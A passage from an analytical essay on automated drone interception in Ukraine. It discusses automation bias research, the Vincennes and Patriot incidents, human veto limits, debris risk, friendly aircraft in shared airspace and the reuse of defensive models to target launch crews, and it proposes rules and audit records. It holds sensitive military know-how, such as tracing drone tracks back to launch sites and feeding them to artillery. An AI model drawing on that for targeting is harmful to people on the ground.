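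The reason the cadets did better is also unclear. They knew more about AI and were much better at the task, getting 77% correct during practice against 52%. But in the statistical analysis, neither factor explained the difference, nor did trust in AI, age or sex. Kahn and colleagues suggest military training may be the reason, but the cadets also took the survey three years later, in one country and for course credit.

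The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. But the advice was right or wrong at random, so the description the cadets trusted had no bearing on its accuracy. They had no way of knowing this, and an officer would be in the same position if a supplier overstated its test results.

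Automation bias could be worse in air defence than in these experiments. About half of the advice in the surveys was wrong, while a useful identification system is right nearly every time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found more automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems of varying accuracy. In the earlier example, officers with a map caught seven of a route model's ten mistakes. If a better model made only two mistakes and the officers caught neither, two would remain instead of three, but the officers' check would add nothing.

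The surveys also tested only whether people follow bad advice, not whether they miss a threat because the software gave no warning. The second mistake is the more likely of the two when software filters out most tracks before an officer sees them.

The official inquiry into the Vincennes incident states that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft, and that this remained a matter for human judgement. It therefore does not support Kahn and colleagues' account of the incident as a case of algorithm aversion, in which Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the result. The crew got the altitude wrong, but they did not overrule an identification from Aegis.

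### Making the check worth more

Showing the uncertainty in a route prediction is a simple remedy, provided that the numbers are calibrated. An officer with 18 seconds can take in "substation 60%, rail junction 30%" but not a page of explanation. More detail can also do harm, since Kahn and colleagues report that explanations that are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

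The display should also make the most important measurements hard to misread. After the Vincennes disaster, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs recommended that the ship's large screen show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, so officers would not have to look back and forth between displays. For drones, the equivalent measurements would be the track's recent turns and the time since the last sensor reading.

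Holland Michel suggests interfaces that make the user think before acting, for instance by requiring a check with another source before approving an attack. This addresses the condition of independent information, and Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that independent verification is among the most effective remedies. An officer facing a propeller drone easily has time for a 20-second cross-check, but in the jet example the officer would have to start it earlier.

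Training takes no time during an attack because crews do it beforehand. The Patriot inquiry indicates that it should include false alarms and the threats that are actually present. The Vincennes investigation recommended exercises in which some of the target drones fly like airliners. Ukrainian crews could practise with recordings that contain friendly helicopters, returning interceptors and wrong predictions. The West Point results are encouraging, but they do not show which part of a cadet's education helped, so it is not known how much such exercises would help.

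Commanders can also decide in advance, while they have time to think, where, when and against what a weapon may fire. Article 36 argues that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area or a longer duration always means less control, because people and objects come and go and the commander's own aims may change. If two friendly aircraft cross an area every hour, a four-hour authorisation puts an average of eight at risk of being fired on by mistake, compared with 0.5 for a 15-minute authorisation.

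Limits set in advance fail if the people setting them judge badly, as happened with the Patriot's classification criteria. Before relying on similar rules for drones, an air force should test them on recordings of its own flights and count how many friendly aircraft they would have marked as targets.

If the crew launched an interceptor before the officer had decided, as SkyFall's plan might allow, the officer would have up to about three times as long to decide as the 18 seconds in the jet example. An interceptor that takes off 50 seconds after detection meets the drone about 56 seconds later, almost 4 km from the power station. The crew will waste some flights on tracks that turn out to be harmless, which it can afford with cheap interceptors but not with missiles.

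If the interceptor attacks unless the officer stops it, more attacks will happen without anyone checking them as the number of drones grows. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that involving a person does not guarantee effective control when a system works far faster than people can. A veto is therefore a reasonable safeguard when the officer has only one or two tracks to check, but a weak one in a mass attack.

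### When checking costs lives

Commanders can reply that taking time to check is also risky. In 1987, a year before the Vincennes disaster, Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors. The US Navy then revised its rules to make clear that captains did not have to be shot at before defending their ships. According to the 1988 inquiry, Rogers could hardly have cleared up every ambiguity and still protected his ship. If the track in Kuwait had been a real anti-radiation missile, the Patriot crew might have died waiting for the computer to reclassify it.

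The harm that checking can cause is easy to overlook. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcome is the same. An officer who lets a drone through while checking may therefore be blamed less than one who shoots down a friendly aircraft.

The two risks can be roughly compared. Suppose 100 drones attack in one night and a human check lowers the share shot down from 85% to 80%. Five more drones get through, and if each kills 0.1 people on average, the check leads to 0.5 more deaths. To save as many lives, it would need a 25% chance of preventing an attack on a friendly aircraft with two people on board. Under an air route used by airliners with 290 people on board, a chance of one in 580 would be enough. Airspace without civilian traffic therefore justifies a faster and less thorough check than the Persian Gulf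 did in 1988.

How much a human check weakens the defense also depends on the drone's speed. Against a few propeller drones, a 15-second check fits easily into the available time and may not weaken the defense at all. Commanders could require approval for slow tracks and let the system attack fast ones within limits set in advance. But fighter aircraft are fast too, and Ukraine's F-16s hunt the same jet drones. If the system is allowed to attack fast tracks without approval, commanders have to keep the fighters out of the area it defends or make sure it always has their current positions.

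## Whether automated force is easier to justify against drones

Many people who object to a machine deciding to kill a person see little wrong with one that shoots down a Geran. Their argument has four premises:

1. The target carries no people.
2. It is on its way to cause harm.
3. People cannot respond fast enough to a large attack.
4. The defence covers a limited area for a limited time.

Some conclude that automated force is acceptable against drones even where it would be wrong against people. The American directive on autonomous weapons reflects similar reasoning by exempting human-supervised defensive weapons that target equipment from senior review.

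### Who defends the argument and who limits it

In *A Concept of Operations for Armed Autonomous Systems* (2006), the US Navy engineer John Canning wrote "Let the machines target other machines" and "Let men target men". He had a practical motive, since giving every armed robot its own operator would make large numbers of them too expensive. Under his proposal, a machine could attack the enemy's weapons but not the soldiers using them, which he compared to targeting the bow and arrow but not the archer.

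Canning's precedents include an American mine that fired a torpedo at submarines but not at surface ships. Submarines have crews, and he accepted that people might die as a "secondary consequence" of an attack on a weapon. His rule therefore limits what a machine may aim at but still allows it to kill people. An uncrewed aircraft is a better case for automation than a submarine because it has no one aboard to kill.

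*Robots and Respect*, an article on the ethics of autonomous weapons, notes that many people feel there is something wrong with robots killing people, even when it is clear who is responsible. The laws of war offer a more specific reason to distinguish people from drones. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) explains that a soldier can surrender or fall wounded seconds before an attack, which makes the attack illegal. A drone can do neither, so it almost always remains a lawful target. A 1997 treaty makes a similar distinction for mines, banning those that a person sets off but not anti-vehicle mines.

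The ICRC would still limit where, for how long and how often an autonomous weapon may attack objects. These limits apply whether or not anyone is inside the object, since the ICRC's examples of permissible targets include tanks, warships and fighter jets.

Campaigners disagree about how much supervision a defensive weapon needs. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, consider a human veto enough when the weapon defends a site or vehicle with people in it, as Phalanx and Iron Dome do. They want a person to choose the target by default and governments to agree internationally on such exceptions. Sharkey and Brehm (2014), in *Losing control of our humanity*, reject a veto with a short time limit because it reinforces automation bias and leaves the operator no room for doubt. They add that automatic defences had until then operated in fairly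 uncluttered places without civilians.

Sharkey and Brehm are right that a veto lasting a few seconds is a weak form of human control. But if the target is certainly an uncrewed weapon, a person has less to question. Whether such a short veto is enough therefore depends on how certain the defenders can be about the target and on the danger to people on the ground below.

### Debris and misses

Shooting down a drone can harm people on the ground, even if nobody is on board. The wreckage falls, and the warhead may still explode when it lands. Missiles that miss the drone also fall to the ground.

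Without air resistance, wreckage falling from a height h would land after √(2h/g) seconds, where g is 9.81 m/s². From 2,000 m, that is about 20 seconds. In that time, wreckage from a propeller drone flying at 180 km/h would travel about 1 km forward, and wreckage from a jet drone flying at 600 km/h about 3.4 km. Air resistance shortens these distances, but a damaged drone that still has its wings can glide further. To protect a town from debris, defenders therefore have to hit the drone well before it reaches the town or wait until it has passed.

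Route prediction can help defenders choose where to shoot down a drone. Suppose a drone that reaches its target kills 0.1 people on average, and wreckage that falls on a town along the way kills 0.05. Firing over the town with an 80% chance of a hit results in 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.06 expected deaths. Waiting until the drone is over the empty fields beyond, with a 70% chance of a hit, results in 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. Waiting is better unless the chance of a hit over the fields is below 40%. An automatic system that fires at the first opportunity would fire over the town, which is the worse option here.

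The calculation also leaves out whether the risk is shared fairly. The people in the town bear the risk from the wreckage, while those who benefit from the interception may live near a power station 50 km away.

Public figures do not show how large the risk from falling wreckage is. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) counted at least 293 civilians killed and 1,990 injured in June, the highest monthly total since April 2022. The Star's *UN reports jump in Ukraine civilian toll driven by drone attacks* (2026) adds that short-range drones killed 418 people in the first half of the year. The UN office did not break the totals down further, so they do not show how many people were hurt by wreckage.

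Shooting down a drone is legally an attack, because Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the enemy, "whether in offence or in defence". Defenders must therefore take precautions to protect people below and must not cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC argues that before switching on an autonomous weapon, the user must assess whether each strike it might carry out would meet these requirements.

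The ICRC also wants to restrict autonomous weapons to situations where no civilians are present. Taken literally, this would rule out automatic interception over Kyiv, where stopping a drone may save the most lives. For uncrewed targets, a better rule would compare the expected harm with and without the interception. That would require reliable estimates of the harm from falling debris, which an air force could make by recording where wreckage lands and whom it injures.

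### Crewed aircraft in the same sky

Defenders see a track before they see the aircraft, and the track does not show whether anyone is on board. On 1 October 2026, during a large drone attack on Russia's Voronezh region, the crew of a Russian Su-35 fighter reportedly mistook a Russian Mi-8 helicopter for a drone and shot it down, killing three people. The Insider's *Three killed after Russian Su-35 downs Mi-8 helicopter in Voronezh Region* (2026) cites several pro-war Telegram channels for this account, and Ukrainian sources gave a similar one. One channel said the helicopter was taking off in response to the drone alert. The independent outlet Astra reported that in March Russian air defences shot down another Mi-8 near Millerovo airfield, also killing three people.

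People made the October mistake, so it is not evidence that software would do worse. A well-tested recognition program might have prevented it. But the case for automated force against uncrewed targets applies only if the defence can reliably tell which targets are uncrewed.

Ukraine's own tactics make this harder. Defense Express' *Ukrainian Mi-8 Helicopters Armed With Interceptor Drones for the First Time* describes Mi-8s that can reportedly carry up to 12 interceptors each. An An-28 light transport plane and what appears to be an An-32 near Kyiv also carry them. The helicopters have to fly where the drones are, and a Mi-8 can fly at about the same speed and height as a propeller-driven Geran, so neither speed nor height is enough to distinguish them.

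Some Ukrainian helicopters now have a remotely operated gun called Khyzhak, which locks on to a drone and tracks it automatically. Anton Pyzhykov, a procurement specialist at the Prytula charity foundation, told RBC-Ukraine that the gun's longer range lets the helicopter stay clear of debris. The extra distance could also reduce the danger from other weapons aimed at the same drone.

An aircraft's failure to answer an identification query is poor proof that it is hostile. Its transponder may have failed, as the Tornado's probably did over Kuwait, or its crew may have switched off an ordinary civilian transponder to avoid revealing their position. Transponders are therefore an imperfect safeguard for crewed aircraft, although supporters of automation can cite them alongside no-fire zones and altitude limits.

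A no-fire zone works well around an airfield, but a helicopter hunting drones needs a zone that moves with it. At 230 km/h, the helicopter travels 640 m between position reports that arrive every ten seconds. If the link fails for a minute, it could be almost 4 km from its last reported position. The zone has to allow for that distance, and the automatic weapons can't fire at any drone inside it.

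Altitude limits avoid the need for constant reports. For example, helicopters could stay below 1,000 m while automatic interceptors attack only above 1,500 m. Russia could respond by flying more drones at low altitude, where the defenders would need human approval to fire. The division still seems reasonable, because propeller drones are slow enough to allow a human check if sensors detect them early.

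The safest arrangement would combine these measures and allow automatic fire only while the system has a current list of friendly aircraft. If the list stopped arriving, firing would again require human approval. Otherwise, crewed aircraft would lose their main protection without anyone having decided to remove it.

### Whether every drone threatens someone

An armed Geran on course for a city is clearly dangerous, but many of the aircraft in an attack are decoys. Others carry cameras. Jamming sends some off course, and these may crash in an empty field.

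Whether a drone is a decoy makes little difference to defenders' legal right to fire at it. The ICRC treats enemy weapons as military objectives by nature, so defenders do not have to show that a particular drone will kill someone. It matters more for how much harm they may risk to stop the drone. Shooting down a foam decoy over a town still drops wreckage on people but prevents hardly any damage.

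Automatic weapons need to recognise enemy drones reliably and estimate the harm each one is likely to do. That estimate depends partly on predicting the drone's route. Some risk from debris may be justified if a drone has a 60% chance of attacking a power station, but probably not if it is losing height over farmland.

### How often there is no time to decide

In the earlier example, an officer had 238 seconds to deal with a propeller drone and 18 seconds for a jet drone. The need for speed therefore supports automation against some targets and not others, even in the same attack.

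The size of an attack can also be a misleading guide to whether officers have time to check each drone. NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* reports that Ukraine intercepted 146 jet drones in a single daytime raid in late September. If the drones arrived evenly, ten officers taking 15 seconds per drone would each need less than four minutes in total to check them all. Checking becomes difficult when several drones reach the same post at once. Commanders could prepare for that by allowing automatic fire only when more fast tracks arrive than the officers on duty can check.

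The ICRC adds that an autonomous weapon's speed does not excuse its users from precautions that another weapon would have allowed. If an interceptor that needs human approval could stop the drone just as well with less risk to civilians, the law may require the defenders to use it.

A shortage of time can also result from earlier decisions about how many radars to buy and how many officers to train. Those decisions do not make automation wrong, since a country under attack cannot buy everything. But an air force that cuts officers to save money cannot then treat the shortage of officers as an unavoidable reason to remove human approval.

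Automating other steps can also help. Khyzhak's operator no longer has to keep the gun on the target by hand, although the system is not meant for jet drones.

### From one ship to a whole country

A Phalanx gun protects one ship, and its crew can switch it off when the danger has passed. Ukraine has to defend about 600,000 km², and the full-scale war is in its fifth year. Militarnyi's *Over the Past Month, 1,200 Shaheds Were Shot Down Over Ukraine* (2026) attributes 1,200 kills in a month, or about 40 a day, to one type of interceptor, the Bullet.

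An error rate that is acceptable for a ship's gun may be far too high for a national air defence network, which has many more engagements. Suppose an automatic system attacks a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 engagements. A ship's gun with ten engagements a year would do so about once in a thousand years. A national network with 5,000 engagements a month, close to the number of Shahed-type drones that Ukraine reported shooting down in October, would do so about every two months.

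*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the American policy group ARI, argues that the most urgent issue in military AI generally is the use of modern systems in a wider range of settings than earlier, more bounded ones, not autonomy itself.

Commanders could divide Ukraine into about 1,500 squares, each 20 km wide, and authorise automatic fire in each square for a short time. Renewing every authorisation every 15 minutes would take 144,000 decisions a day, so officers would soon approve them without thinking. Route prediction could reduce the number of decisions by showing which squares a drone might enter next. This would work better for propeller drones, which fly 45 km in 15 minutes, than for jets, which fly 150 km.

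The comparison with older weapons also fails for technical reasons. Amoroso and Tamburrini say that learned decision-making, loitering (circling while waiting for a target) and swarming require more human control because they make a weapon less predictable. An interceptor that learns to recognise drones and searches an area for them has two of these features, so the exception for ships' guns does not automatically extend to it.

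### From the drone back to its crew

Defenders can trace a drone's track back towards the people who launched it, but one track seldom leads straight to them. Suppose radar first detects a drone 100 km from its launch site and measures its heading with an error of 3 degrees. Even if the drone has flown straight, the line traced back misses the site by about 5 km. Combining the tracks of 25 drones from the same site could reduce the error to about 1 km if their heading errors are independent. If all 25 turned at the same waypoint before radar detected them, combining more tracks would not reduce the error caused by the turn.

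Near the front, where distances are shorter, a line traced back from a drone detected 5 km from its launch site misses the site by only 260 m for the same error in heading. The line still may not show where along it the drone was launched, or where the pilot is. *SoK* (2019), a survey of research on drone security, listed locating the operator of a hostile drone as an open question.

According to CSIS's *Understanding the Military AI Ecosystem of Ukraine*, Ukrainian soldiers enter enemy coordinates into a program called Kropyva, which does the aiming calculations and sends them with the coordinates to the nearest available artillery battery. Between 90 and 95% of artillery units use it, and it can cut the time from order to strike by up to a factor of ten. Developers could hypothetically let drone-tracking software enter the coordinates instead, which would allow an air-defence system to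 start artillery attacks on people without any new weapon.

The argument for automatic defence gives little support to an automatic attack on the launch site, where people are present and the drone has already left. The crew may be preparing another drone, which makes them a lawful and important target, but defenders usually have minutes rather than seconds to examine the site. Waiting can still let the launcher escape, since a truck driving at 60 km/h can be 10 km away after ten minutes.

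Targets on the ground are also harder to identify. Russia reportedly disguises some launchers as civilian trucks. The ICRC gives a similar example, in which a weapon meant to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack the trucks of fleeing civilians.

Canning's distinction between weapons and people does not solve this problem. A launcher is the "bow" in his comparison, so his rule would let a machine attack it even with the crew standing beside it. In his presentation, he also suggests that armed robots should defend themselves against incoming fire, and he lists "Kill the source" under that heading. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people directly might not cover attacks on a purpose-built launcher either, because the launcher is a military object.

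### Using defensive models for attack

Developers can reuse what a predictive model has learned without tracing any individual drone. A forecast that drones will take off from a certain area between 02:00 and 04:00 also predicts when launch crews will be there. NATO's adapted bird-population model describes the density and movement of Russian forces, which could help to avoid or attack them. Route-planning software can also find the best path for a Ukrainian drone if it has data on Russian air defences.

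An error rate that is acceptable in defence can be unacceptable in attack. In the earlier forecasting example, only 14% of the model's warnings were right, which was enough to justify putting a crew on alert. If an army shelled a launch area after every warning, 86% of the attacks would hit places where nobody was about to launch a drone. Developers therefore need to test a model again when its purpose changes, even if its code does not.

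CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the American military's definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs force. The paper also calls for the United States to adopt such software faster, so the proposal does not come from opponents of the technology. The broader definition could cover a forecast that feeds directly into a target list, but probably not one that analysts use only to decide where to point a camera.

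### A rule for drones and a rule for people

Governments could allow automatic attacks on uncrewed aircraft in flight but require human judgement for every attack on a target on the ground. A rule based on where the target is would be easier to apply than one based on whether a weapon is "defensive", since an army can also describe a strike on a launch site as defence.

Designers could build part of the rule into the interceptor. For example, it could be set to reject any target that is less than 30 m above the ground or moving slower than 100 km/h. These limits would exclude people and parked trucks but still allow an attack on a Geran flying 50 m above a river at 180 km/h. A human would have to approve attacks on slow quadcopters. The limits would not protect a helicopter in forward flight, so the interceptor would still need the list of friendly aircraft.

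A rule for attacks on launch crews could allow software to send a suspected location to an analyst but not directly to a weapon. Before approving the coordinates, the analyst would have to confirm from another source that the crew was there, look for civilians and check for signs of surrender.

Compliance is harder to check because a software update could remove all these limits without changing the interceptor's appearance. The ICRC says that a government must review a weapon again if machine learning changes how it selects or attacks targets. An air force that retrains its models every few weeks would need a quick way to do this. For example, it could require every new version to correctly handle a fixed set of recordings, including helicopters, trucks and people, before use.

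Keeping records of each engagement would also help. Canning proposed storing sensor data from before and during every attack, mainly to expose attempts to trick the machine. The records could also include the software version, the settings, who approved the attack and how long the approval took. If 1% of engagements broke the rule, a random sample of 300 records would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one violation.

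The air force could immediately send an outside body a short digital fingerprint of each record, which would no longer match if someone later altered the record. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the operation. Fingerprints would not expose attacks that the air force had never recorded, so inspectors would also need to compare the number of records with the number of interceptors and shells used.

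Russia and Ukraine are very unlikely to let each other inspect such records during the war. Military lawyers, parliamentary committees and allies that pay for the weapons are more likely to get access. They should look closely at how quickly officers approved attacks on launch crews, because an officer who approves a strike two seconds after the coordinates appear cannot have checked for civilians.
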